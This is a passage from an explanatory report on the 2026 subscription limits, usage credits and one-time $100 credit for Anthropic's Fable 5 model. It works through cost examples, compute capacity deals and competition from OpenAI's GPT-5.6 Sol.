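More generally, a subscriber who has used F units on Fable 5 and O units on other models can still spend the smaller of two amounts on Fable 5: 50 − F, which is what remains under the Fable cap, and 100 − F − O, which is what remains of the whole week's allowance. The second amount is smaller once the subscriber has used more than 50 units on other models.

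| Units already used on other models | Units available for Fable 5 | Units left for other models if Fable 5 uses its full amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |

The order in which someone uses the models therefore affects how much Fable 5 they can use. Someone who starts the week with Fable 5 can use all 50 units and still have 50 for other models, but heavy use of Opus 4.8 first can leave fewer than 50 units for Fable 5.

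### How much faster Fable 5 uses the limit

Anthropic's help page confirms that Fable models use up the weekly limit faster than other models, but it gives no ratio. The usual estimate is that Fable 5 uses it at twice the rate of Opus 4.8. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* (2026) derived this figure from the API prices, and Why Try AI's *Do You Even Need Claude Fable 5?* stated it in June without giving a source.

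Fable 5 costs exactly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newer models split text into tokens differently, which produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, so some people might multiply the two increases and wrongly conclude that Fable 5 costs 2.6 times as much. Future Stack Reviews' *Auditing a Model You Can See But Can't Price* points out that Opus 4.8 splits text the same way, so the extra 30% applies to both models and doesn't change the ratio.

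But subscription limits need not follow API prices. When Anthropic released the successor model Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the API price of rereading stored text from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. At about the same time, Max subscribers complained on Reddit that the new model was using up their five-hour limit within 15 to 20 minutes. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that the price cut applied only to usage billed by the token, which does not include usage within a subscription's limits.

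If a typical task takes one unit of usage with Opus 4.8 and two with Fable 5, a weekly limit of 100 units covers 100 tasks with Opus 4.8 alone. A subscriber who uses the full 50-unit Fable share gets 25 tasks from Fable 5 and 50 from Opus 4.8, or 75 in total. A subscriber who has already used 70 units on other models has 30 left, enough for 15 Fable 5 tasks. If each Fable 5 task took three units instead of two, the full share would cover only 16.

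This also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a task. Fable 5 may need fewer attempts on a hard problem, in which case it would use less of the subscriber's allowance than the ratio suggests. On an easy task that Opus 4.8 would get right the first time, Fable 5 uses twice as much of the allowance.

### Two misreadings of the 50%

The announcement's phrase "at 50% of limits" is easy to misunderstand. In a 12 July post that Willison also quoted, Anthropic had told subscribers more clearly that they could use "up to half of your weekly usage limit on Fable 5".

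According to Anthropic's help page, subscribers do not get 50% extra usage for Fable 5. If they did, a subscriber with a limit of 100 units could use 150 in total.

The other misreading is that Fable 5 has its own normal allowance, which Anthropic cut in half. Android Authority implied this when it wrote that subscribers would get about "50% of the model's normal usage limits". Fable 5 had no separate allowance. A subscriber who used only Fable 5 would not notice the error, since both readings allow 50 units. But someone who had already used 70 units on other models would expect 50 more for Fable 5 and find only 30.

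The maximum usage for Fable 5 had halved since the June launch. According to Roo, PCWorld quoted a user who complained that it was "not a good look to bring Fable back and then half the usage."

### Whether the Claude Code promotion enlarged the share

The 50% promotion in Claude Code may also have raised the Fable share, from 50 units to 75 for someone who worked only there. If Anthropic instead calculated the cap from the standard limit, the promotion added room only for other models. Anthropic's help pages don't state which method it used.

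The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* and The News International's *Anthropic ends temporary Claude Fable 5 rollout, updates subscription access* (2026) both assumed that the Fable share would shrink when the promotion ended on 20 July. Whether or not the two were linked, the date was wrong. Anthropic had announced the extension on a help page dated 18 July, two days before The News International published its article.

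A subscriber could have answered the question by using only Fable 5, only in Claude Code, and then comparing the two meters in the usage settings. The share was half of the raised limit if the weekly meter stood at 50% when the Fable meter reached 100%, and half of the standard limit if it stood at 33%.

### What happens at the cap

As in the temporary windows, a subscriber who reaches the Fable cap can switch to another Claude model or pay with usage credits. Switching works only if some of the weekly limit is left. In the 100-unit example, someone who has used 50 units on Fable 5 and 50 on Opus 4.8 has none left for any model.

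The five-hour limit can stop work much sooner. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a session allows 10 units. At the assumed rate, five Fable tasks would use up the session, and the subscriber would have to wait even with 40 units of the Fable share left. Using the whole share would take at least five sessions.

Switching models does not help a subscriber who has reached the five-hour or weekly limit. According to the Claude Code guide claudefa.st, those limits apply to every model, while the Fable cap applies only to Fable models. A subscriber who gets a limit message therefore needs to check which limit it refers to.

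Switching models partway through a long conversation also adds to the cost, according to mcp.directory's guide, because the new model has to process the whole conversation again without the usual saving on cached text. For a 200,000-token conversation, that step would cost $1 with Opus 4.8 at API rates. The guide advises switching at a natural break, such as when Fable 5 has finished a plan and another model can carry it out.

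Dividing the work this way also suits the cap, which reserves half of the weekly limit for other models. In Claude Code, a programmer can keep Fable 5 in charge and assign parts of the job to subagents, which are separate copies of Claude that can run on cheaper models. One Reddit user who gave the work to Sonnet subagents reported no drop in quality and a much lower token bill. The user gave no figures, but this arrangement would use up the Fable share more slowly, because only the planning and checking would count towards it.

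Programmers can also use up the share by mistake. Selecting Fable 5 during a Claude Code session makes it the default for new sessions, so someone who chooses it for one hard problem and forgets to switch back will use it for small corrections too.

### How quickly users reached their limits

Several users published figures on how fast Fable 5 used up their allowance, all before the lasting terms began. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, calculated the API price of a day's work. mcp.directory quoted a programmer's complaint from Reddit. Rentier Digital's *I Found Claude Fable 5's Best Use Case* describes its author's experience and collects other people's accounts from online forums. *Debunking the Fable 5 misconceptions*, a written summary of a video, gives a figure for a developer named Theo.

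| User and date | Plan | Task | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, 9 June | Max, $100 | Mostly programming, over about 5.5 hours | Not stated | Used tokens worth $110.42 at API rates |
| Reddit user quoted by mcp.directory, June | Max 5x | Two Claude Code threads at once | Max, with Ultracode | Reached the five-hour limit in about 30 minutes and spent $100 in credits |
| Rentier Digital, early July | Not stated | Cleaning up an online checkout | Ultracode | Used 75% of a "monthly quota" |
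| Subscriber cited by Rentier Digital, early July | Max, $200 | Not stated | Not stated | Used about 20% of a week's quota in a day |
| Theo, early July | Not stated | A heavy day's work | Not stated | Used 23% of the Fable share |

Willison's figure is the best documented. It includes $99.26 for one session in which Fable 5 changed the software Datasette Agent so that it could pause mid-task and ask the user for approval. The session used 78.2 million tokens at an average of $1.27 per million. New input costs $10 per million, so nearly all of these tokens must have been stored text that the model reread at each step for $1 per million.

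All of this fitted within a $100 subscription, so the weekly limit on that plan was worth at least $110 at API rates. The 50% promotion for Claude Code was running at the time, and without it the limit would have been worth at least $74. If Anthropic counted use the same way after 20 July, the Fable share on this plan was worth at least half of that, which is $37 a week or about $160 a month. A subscriber who used the whole share would therefore get well over the monthly fee in value. The true value could be much higher, because Willison did not report reaching the weekly limit.

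The Reddit user fared much worse on the same plan. They started two threads, went to breakfast, and came back to find the five-hour limit used up and $100 in credits gone. Both threads were running at maximum effort with Ultracode, a Claude Code setting that makes the model reason at great length and lets it start subagents without asking. mcp.directory at first blamed Fable 5 for stories like this one, but after reading the original threads, it concluded that the worst cases combined the model with the highest effort settings and several sessions at once.

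Willison asked Fable 5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at each of five effort levels. The drawing cost about 10 cents at low effort, 11 at medium, 10 at high, 30 at extra high and 72 at maximum. Moving from high, the default in Claude Code, to maximum multiplied the cost by about seven, while moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 only doubles the price per token. Willison ran one small prompt once at each level, and the slightly lower cost at high than at medium suggests that chance played a part, but the increase above high effort is too large to dismiss as chance.

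The Rentier Digital article describes a session in which its writer turned on Ultracode and asked Claude to "clean up the checkout flow, it's a mess", without saying which files to change. Claude Code started subagents on the payment logic, the shipping calculator and an unrelated settings page. The headline puts the loss at 75% of a monthly quota, but the article also mentions a dashboard showing 0%, and Claude subscriptions have five-hour and weekly limits, not monthly ones, so it is unclear which limit was nearly used up. In another case in the article, 62 subagents reached the five-hour limit in 18 minutes, but those ran on Opus 4.8, so enough parallel work will evidently exhaust a session on the cheaper model too.

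The last two results in the table look similar but may differ by nearly a factor of two. At 23% of the Fable share a day, Theo could have worked for a little over four days. If the $200 subscriber's 20% referred to the overall weekly limit and all of the use was on Fable 5, it equalled 40% of the Fable share, and at that rate the share would run out in two and a half days.

### What these reports cannot show

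Five reports cannot show what a typical subscriber experienced. People are more likely to post about an allowance that ran out quickly than about one that lasted all week. Rentier Digital warns that its cases are not a measured average.

These users' reports also don't show how much faster Fable 5 uses the limit than Opus 4.8. To measure that, someone would have to give both models the same task at the same effort level and read the meter before and after each run, preferably several times. None of these users did this. They were also under different rules, because the June reports predate the Fable cap.

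Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 add another source of error, because a Claude Code session then stays on that model until the user switches back. Future Stack Reviews warned that a test of Fable 5 can become a test of two models unless the tester records which one replied. Unrecorded fallbacks would tend to make Fable 5 appear to use less of the plan's limit than it does, especially in programming, where the stricter July classifier raised more false alarms.

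### Why a task had no visible price

Subscribers could see how much they were using but not what a particular task cost. Future Stack Reviews tested Fable 5 with a Max 5x account on 2 July and found that Claude Code showed usage in tokens, the Claude app showed it as a percentage, and dollars appeared only once a subscriber began paying with credits. Anthropic published no way to convert the percentage into tokens or dollars.

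Token counts alone don't give the price, because new input, stored text and output all have different rates. Willison got a dollar figure by using AgentsView, a separate program that tracks the use of coding tools, and entering Fable 5's prices by hand. That figure was the cost at API rates, not the share of the weekly limit. According to claudefa.st, Claude Code's usage command calculates its figures from the history on one computer, so it misses work done on another laptop or in the web app.

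A careful subscriber could still budget by percentage. If a task moved the Fable meter from 10% to 14%, about 25 similar tasks would use up the week's share. The subscriber would have to avoid other Fable use during the test, and large tasks work best because rounding can hide a small one. The missing conversion matters most at the cap, when similar tasks start to cost extra money instead of using 4% of an allowance already paid for.

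In a late August post announcing September's lower Claude Code limits, Anthropic promised subscribers "more visibility and control" over their usage (quoted in Reece, 2026).

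## Usage credits and the one-time $100

On 20 July 2026, the weekly limit on Pro plans and standard Team seats stopped covering Fable 5. Subscribers on these plans could still choose the model in the Claude apps, but they paid for every request, even if they had used none of their weekly limit. Pro subscribers now needed credits to start using Fable 5, not just to continue after reaching a limit. Fable 5 no longer counted toward their weekly limit, so they could use all of it on other models.

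### How usage credits work

Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how individual subscribers set up credits. They turn credits on in the usage settings, add a payment method and buy a balance in advance. Anthropic then deducts the cost of each request at API rates. People who subscribed through a phone app have to set up credits on the website.

A monthly spend limit caps the subscriber's spending unless they set it to unlimited. Optional auto-reload buys more credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen amount. Paid use stops when the balance runs out if auto-reload is off, but it can continue indefinitely if auto-reload is on and the monthly limit is set to unlimited.

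Credits also pay for other models once a subscriber reaches a five-hour or weekly limit. They apply from the next request, and the app shows "Now using credits." A Pro subscriber who turned credits on only for Fable 5 could therefore spend them on Opus 4.8 after reaching the five-hour limit, when waiting a few hours would have cost nothing. Turning credits off prevents this but also cuts off Fable 5.

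On Team plans, an account owner buys credits for everyone and can set a monthly limit for the whole organisation. Some organisations can also set limits for individual members. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*, a member can slightly exceed a limit because the system checks the balance before a request and calculates the cost afterwards. A single Fable 5 request with 200,000 tokens of new input costs at least $2, so the excess can be noticeable. Seat-based Enterprise customers pay at the end of the month for what they used.

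Subscribers can pay less than API rates by buying credits in bundles, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Anthropic lists $50 of credits for $45, $250 for $200 and $1,000 for $700. Pro and Max subscribers can buy up to $2,000 of discounted bundles a month, and Team owners up to $3,000. Credits that individuals buy do not expire in most countries, while those for Team plans last 12 months.

### Who qualified for the one-time credit

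The full terms are in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Eligibility depended on the plan a customer held at 11:59pm Pacific Time on 19 July.

| Plan on 19 July 2026 | One-time credit | Fable 5 from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, monthly or annual | $100 | Through usage credits |
| Team, standard seats | $100 per purchased seat, up to $2,500 per organisation | Through usage credits |
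| Max | None | Included |
| Team, premium seats | None | Included |
| Seat-based Enterprise, premium seats | None | Included |
| Seat-based Enterprise, standard seats | None | Through usage credits, if the organisation allows them |
| Usage-based Enterprise | None | At API rates |
| Free trial | None | Not included |

People with standard Enterprise seats had to pay for Fable 5, as Pro subscribers did, but got no credit. Anyone who upgraded from Pro to Max over the weekend before the change also got no credit, because they no longer held a Pro plan on the night of 19 July.

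A Team organisation received one shared balance of $100 for each standard seat it had bought, whether or not anyone was using the seat, up to $2,500. The cap took effect above 25 standard seats, so a company with 50 got $50 per seat, and one with 150, the most a Team plan allows, got less than $17. Any member could draw on the balance, so a few heavy users could spend it before their colleagues had tried the model, unless the owner could set individual limits.

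### Claiming and spending it

Pro subscribers had to claim the credit through a prompt in Claude or a banner in their usage settings, and add a payment method if they had none on file. On a Team plan, only an owner or primary owner could claim it, and other members did not see the offer.

Anthropic made the credit available gradually from 20 July, so some subscribers may have lost their included access before they could claim it. Subscribers had until 11:59pm Pacific Time on 2 August to claim the credit, which expired at the same hour on 17 September regardless of when they claimed it. Someone who claimed on the first day had 60 days to spend it, counting the first and last, while someone who claimed on the final day had 46 days left. According to one sentence on Anthropic's page, the credit lasts 60 days from when it becomes available, which would have given some people longer, but the page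 gives the fixed date in two other places.

Subscribers could spend the credit on any Claude model, even after reaching an ordinary limit. They could not put it towards an upgrade to Max, because Anthropic's general terms for promotional credits exclude subscription fees, seat charges and taxes. They also could not exchange it for cash or transfer it.

The rules on cancelling are less clear. Under the general terms, customers who cancel forfeit promotional credit unless the specific offer provides otherwise. According to this offer's page, they can use any remaining credit after cancelling, but the page also lists being on an eligible plan as a condition. A subscriber who planned to cancel would have been safer spending the credit first.

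### What $100 buys

At API rates, $100 buys 10 million input tokens or 2 million output tokens of Fable 5. A task with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $2 for the input and $1 for the output, so the credit covers 33 such tasks. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so each of these tasks involves reading about 150,000 words and writing about 15,000.

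Opus 4.8 costs half as much, so the same $100 buys 20 million input tokens or 4 million output tokens. The task costs $1.50, so the credit covers it 66 times. But Pro subscribers already had Opus 4.8 in their plan, so spending the credit on it made sense only after they reached a usage limit.

These figures assume that the model processes each piece of text once, which is about right for a single question on a long document but not for a conversation or a coding job. Claude rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length, according to Oz in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. In tests at Upstash, the software company where Oz works, each documentation query used 80,000 to 140,000 tokens, of which the model wrote only 1,000 to 3,000.

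Suppose the same task takes ten steps, and at each step Fable 5 receives 20,000 new tokens and writes 2,000. At each step after the first, the model also has to process the earlier conversation again, which is 198,000 tokens long by the tenth step. Over all ten steps it processes 1.19 million input tokens instead of 200,000. The input then costs $11.90 and the whole task $12.90, so the $100 credit covers only seven such tasks.

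Prompt caching, which reuses stored text at a lower price, removes most of this extra cost. For Fable 5, storing text for five minutes cost $12.50 per million tokens (1.25 times the normal input price), storing it for an hour cost $20 (twice the normal price), and each rereading cost $1 (a tenth). EvoLink's *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing* (2026) confirmed these prices on 11 July, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) still listed them on 31 August, along with Opus 4.8 prices that were half as high.

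With five-minute storage, the ten-step task costs $4.70. Storing 218,000 tokens costs $2.73, rereading 972,000 costs 97 cents, and the output costs $1.

| How the task runs | Fable 5, per task | Tasks for $100 | Opus 4.8, per task | Tasks for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | $3.00 | 33 | $1.50 | 66 |
| Ten steps, no caching | $12.90 | 7 | $6.45 | 15 |
| Ten steps, with caching | $4.70 | 21 | $2.35 | 42 |

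Claude Code handles caching automatically, so the last row is the most realistic for programmers. Even with caching, extending the conversation to 20 steps raises the cost to $11.62, while two separate ten-step conversations would cost $9.40, so starting a new conversation for unrelated work saves money.

Pauses can also raise the cost. Rereading the finished ten-step conversation costs about 24 cents if the user returns within five minutes. Once the stored text expires, processing and storing it again costs $2.75. According to Oz, adding a tool or switching web search on or off partway through a task also means the text must be processed and stored again, because the stored version no longer matches the start of the conversation.

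### Bills from real use

sheets.works' *Day One with Fable* (2026) shows how much rereading matters. It recorded one user's day of Claude Code use in June, when the user's plan still included Fable 5. At API rates, that day's use would have cost $210.15.

| Type of token | Tokens | Cost at API rates |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 77,885 | $0.78 |
| Text stored for reuse | 3,049,291 | $38.12 |
| Stored text reread | 124,342,586 | $124.34 |
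| Output | 938,211 | $46.91 |

Rereading made up 59% of the bill, even at a tenth of the normal input price. Without caching, the day would have cost about $1,320. Output accounted for only 22% of the cost in this log, so shortening the conversations would have saved more than shortening the answers. *Claude Fable 5 agora cobra por consumo* (2026), from the Brazilian developer site iMasters, advised readers to watch how much text the model writes, which is sensible for short requests because output has the highest price per token.

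The one-time credit would have lasted less than half of that day. How long the credit lasts depends heavily on the kind of work, as Willison's first day with the model shows. His long session on Datasette Agent would have used $99.26, almost the entire credit. The other eight sessions that day, which included checking a codebase for type errors and reviewing recent bug reports, cost between 15 cents and $2.81, averaging $1.40. The credit would have paid for about 70 sessions at that average price.

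*Claude Fable 5* (2026), a blog post by another user, gives a much higher estimate of $30 to $100 for a serious run, or about $3,000 a month for three runs a day. At those prices, the $100 credit covers one to three runs. The monthly total is near the low end of the post's range, since 90 runs at $30 cost $2,700.

### Pro with credits compared with Max

After the credit ran out, a Pro subscriber who wanted to keep using Fable 5 had to buy more credits or move to Max. Pro costs $20 a month and the smaller Max plan costs $100, so credits are cheaper for up to $80 of Fable use a month. That covers 17 ten-step tasks with caching, or about four a week. Buying the $250 bundle for $200 raises the break-even point to 21 tasks a month.

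| Ten-step Fable 5 tasks per month | Pro, credits at full price | Pro, credits at 20% off | Max 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $43.50 | $38.80 | $100 |
| 17 | $99.90 | $83.92 | $100 |
| 21 | $118.70 | $98.96 | $100 |
| 30 | $161.00 | $132.80 | $100 |

The table is based on all 30 tasks fitting within the Fable cap on Max. They probably do if the subscriber spreads them over the month. They would then use about $33 a week at API rates, and judging by Willison's figures, the share on the $100 plan was worth at least $37.

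Max also includes five times as much use of other models per session, so it makes sense sooner for someone who often reaches the Pro limits. Irregular users have more reason to stay on Pro, because unused Fable allowance on Max expires at the end of each week, while an individual can usually keep purchased credits until they are needed. A single large job could also exceed a week's Fable share on Max, and the rest would cost extra there too.

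The one-time credit raised the break-even point between Pro and Max for the first two months. Two months cost $40 on Pro and $200 on Max. With the first $100 of Fable use free, a Pro subscriber could use $260 worth, or about 55 ten-step tasks, before Max became cheaper. Most people who were unsure which plan to choose had good reason to claim the credit and see how quickly they spent it.

For very heavy users, credits cost far more than a subscription. Applied Cartography's *ccusage* describes a subscriber on the $200 plan who, before Fable 5 came out, used $2,422.13 worth of tokens in 30 days, about 12 times the monthly fee. Someone paying by the token would have paid the full amount, less any bundle discount.

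Moving a Team member from a standard to a premium seat costs another $100 a month, or $80 with annual billing. A company can upgrade only the members whose Fable use costs more than that and leave everyone else on credits.

### Was it fair compensation?

Android Authority wrote that the credit would make the transition a little easier and that Pro subscribers weren't being left behind. In *Fable 5* (2026), the Spanish newspaper Qué! described the $100 as compensation and the new terms as an attempt to calm users after a chaotic launch.

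The $100 equalled five months of Pro fees. It was also five times the $20 that Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* had offered Pro subscribers in April to mark the launch of bundles.

It is harder to say whether the credit replaced what Pro subscribers had lost. Judging from Willison's use, the Fable share on the $100 Max plan was worth at least $37 a week, or $55 if the Claude Code promotion enlarged it. A Pro session allows a fifth as much use as a session on that plan. If the weekly limits had the same ratio, which Anthropic does not state, the Fable share on Pro was worth at least $7 to $11 a week. Spread over 60 days, the credit came to just under $12 a week. That covered the minimum estimate for about two months, after which Pro subscribers received nothing. Their actual loss may have been larger than the estimate.

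The credit makes more sense as a payment for the July change, which is how Anthropic presented it, than as compensation for the June shutdown. As compensation, it was badly targeted. Max subscribers had lost the same days but did not get the credit, and neither did people who had cancelled in June. Someone who first bought Pro on 19 July had missed nothing and could claim the full $100.

### Did it lead subscribers into metered billing?

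A more critical article from the Hungarian site PCWPlus, *Csak a drágább Claude-csomagokban marad benne a Fable 5*, described Anthropic as steering people on cheaper plans towards paying by usage. Meredith had written a week earlier that this appeared to be the first time a major AI company had sold a frontier model as a metered add-on instead of including it in a subscription.

The way subscribers claimed the credit supports this criticism. Accepting it turned on usage credits and ensured that Anthropic had their payment method. Many would then have grown used to working with Fable 5 before the credit expired, and buying more in September took much less effort than setting up paid use from scratch.

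Requiring people to turn on usage credits to use Fable 5 was unavoidable, because Anthropic had already decided to charge for the model through them. The April offer had also required people to enable paid extra use, so the condition was not new. Requiring a payment method is harder to justify, because a free balance does not need a card.

Claiming the $100 did not commit anyone to paying. Anthropic charged only people who bought more credits, and a subscriber with no other balance and auto-reload off would see a prompt to add funds when the $100 ran out. Subscribers who already had purchased credits or auto-reload on faced a greater risk of spending their own money unintentionally, because Anthropic used the free credit first and then their money, without a separate message.

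## Capacity and competition as explanations

Anthropic attributed its handling of Fable 5 to a shortage of computing capacity. At the June launch it called demand hard to predict and promised to extend the included period if capacity allowed. Willison (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic wanted to know how much people would use the model and how much computing capacity it would have before committing to cheap access for subscribers. Anthropic did not give a separate reason for each July extension. Willison and others thought the real reason for the July decision was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave subscribers a comparable model without an expiry date.

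### Why a larger model strains a flat-fee plan

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Techzine cites an estimate of 2 to 10 trillion weights for Fable 5. If each weight takes one byte, one copy of the model needs 2 to 10 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 to 125 of these chips. Every conversation in progress takes more memory, and the long coding sessions at which Fable 5 excels take the most.

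One copy of a model can serve many people at once. But the more weights the chips have to read for each token, the fewer tokens they can produce in an hour. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed.

Fable 5's higher API price helps pay for the extra chips, but a subscriber's monthly fee stays the same. The weekly limit partly protects Anthropic because Fable 5 uses it up faster, but a more demanding model still increases the load from people who normally stay well below their limits.

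Suppose a subscriber with a weekly limit of 100 units does 40 tasks a week with Opus 4.8, at one unit each. Moving all 40 to Fable 5, at two units each, doubles the load from 40 units to 80 for the same fee. Under the 50% cap, the subscriber can do only 25 of the tasks with Fable 5 and must do the other 15 with Opus 4.8, for a total of 65 units. The cap prevents more than a third of the increase. The subscriber can still use all 100 units, but the cap limits how many chips Anthropic has to set aside for Fable 5.

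Metered billing restrains demand through price. A Pro subscriber who pays $4.70 for a ten-step coding task will probably save Fable 5 for problems that Opus 4.8 cannot solve, and the payment helps cover the capacity the task uses. But metering sets no fixed limit, and someone with enough credits can use more of Fable 5 than any Max plan includes. It therefore protects capacity only if most people are unwilling to pay. The one-time $100 credit weakened the effect of price until it expired in September.

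Anthropic also had to protect service for its business customers. Techzine pointed out that downtime is harder to explain for a company that sells mainly to businesses than for the maker of a consumer chatbot. Many of these customers paid API rates for every token, so Anthropic had good reason to serve them first when chips were short.

Fable 5 may have needed less capacity than its size suggests. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told CNBC that early customers got better value per task because a more intelligent model needs fewer attempts. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* noted that this claim came from feedback that Anthropic had shared and nobody had independently checked.

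### The capacity Anthropic added

Anthropic was short of computing capacity well before it released Fable 5. By May, its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the company had been rationing access.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It expected to have the capacity within the month and said Pro and Max subscribers would benefit directly. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on every plan with an allowance and stopped lowering them at peak hours for Pro and Max. It also listed its other large agreements, most of which would take longer to add capacity.

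| Partner | Size of the agreement | When Anthropic expected the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Colossus 1) | More than 300 megawatts | Within a month of 6 May 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | No date given |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion investment in US infrastructure | No date given |

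In a funding announcement later in May, Anthropic added that it would also have access to chips in Colossus 2, another SpaceX data centre.

The deals support Anthropic's claim that capacity was growing, but they do little to explain its change of plan in July. Anthropic had announced them all before 9 June, so it knew Colossus 1 was coming when it decided to take Fable 5 out of subscriptions on 23 June.

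Between May and October, Anthropic made a series of agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Any agreement made in late June or early July could have given Anthropic computing capacity for Fable 5 that it had not counted on at the launch.

Anthropic may also have learned more about demand. The shutdown had cut its first trial of the model to less than four days, so July was its first chance to observe a full week of use. The deadlines would have inflated that use, because subscribers who expected to lose Fable 5 rushed to use it. Demand would probably have been lower without a deadline, so lasting access would have cost Anthropic less than the July figures suggested.

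### Short-term computing in the November filing

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

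*Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand was higher than expected, so it had to buy capacity at short notice and pay more.

The $5.0 billion was almost as much as the $5.6 billion Anthropic had spent on all its computing in the second quarter. It covered all the short-term capacity, so any premium over long-term prices was only part of it. But if long-term contracts for the same capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit by using them. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

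Anthropic does not mention Fable 5 or subscriptions in its explanation of the loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company discusses Fable elsewhere in the prospectus, in connection with data retention. The quarter also ran until the end of September and included model training, service to business customers and the release of newer models. The published results therefore do not show how much of the $5.0 billion went toward subscribers' use of Fable 5.

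They do confirm that Anthropic needed more computing than it had booked for the quarter in which it made the July decision, and show that it could get more by paying a higher price. On 18 July Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training new models to free chips for Fable 5, but it could also rent chips at short notice. Its decision then depended partly on whether subscribers were worth the extra expense.

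Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity from dedicated data centres, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A further amendment on 10 November put its total commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion of this was due in the 12 months after September. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

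### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI had a similar problem with the US government in June. When it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request and said general release would follow "in the coming weeks". Notebookcheck attributed the restriction to the model's improved ability to find software vulnerabilities. The model became generally available on 9 July in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API.

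Sol cost much less than Fable 5. The table compares Sol's API prices, from *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026), with those of the two Claude models.

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | Task with 200,000 input and 20,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $1.50 |

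Different companies' models split text into tokens differently and may need different amounts of reasoning, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Still, Sol's prices were much closer to Opus 4.8's than to Fable 5's.

ChatGPT subscribers did not have to pay those prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) notes that Sol came with a standard subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), an August announcement of improvements to the model, confirms that ChatGPT Plus and the more expensive ChatGPT Pro included it.

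OpenAI also relaxed its limits three days after the release. In a post that Willison quoted on 12 July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers. It would also reset everyone's usage and make Sol more efficient, so that the same work used less of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic reset its own users' limits at about the same time. Free Press Journal said this drew pointed comments from OpenAI staff.

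There is less evidence on quality. Free Press Journal reported that Sol came close to Fable 5 on several independent benchmarks and cost substantially less per task, but it did not name the benchmarks or give scores. Willison called Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". On 8 July, when only OpenAI's preview results were available, Techzine expected Fable 5 to stay ahead, except perhaps against Sol's ultra mode, which runs four agents in parallel by default.

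Sol could threaten Anthropic's subscriptions without beating Fable 5, because Max subscribers would have compared it with Opus 4.8 if Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Willison argued on 18 July that this made the plan to charge all subscribers by use untenable. The Decoder had reached a similar view after the second extension, which it called a likely response to pressure on prices. It thought Anthropic could not compete with Opus 4.8 alone, especially while cheaper models such as GLM-5.2, Meta's Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 were gaining ground.

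Willison added that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, might also have played a smaller part. He did not say why, and The Decoder did not list it among the rivals, so there is little reason to give it much weight.

### How the explanations fit the dates

Sol cannot be the reason Anthropic first wanted Fable 5 in subscriptions. The company stated that aim on 9 June, a month before Sol's general release. It also announced the first extension on 7 July, two days before ChatGPT subscribers could use Sol.

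But Anthropic must have known that Sol was coming. OpenAI had announced it in June, and on 8 July Techzine cited an Axios report that gave 9 July as the release date. Anthropic moved its own cutoff from 7 to 12 July, so its subscribers still had Fable 5 when Sol arrived. That may have been the purpose of the extension, or a coincidence.

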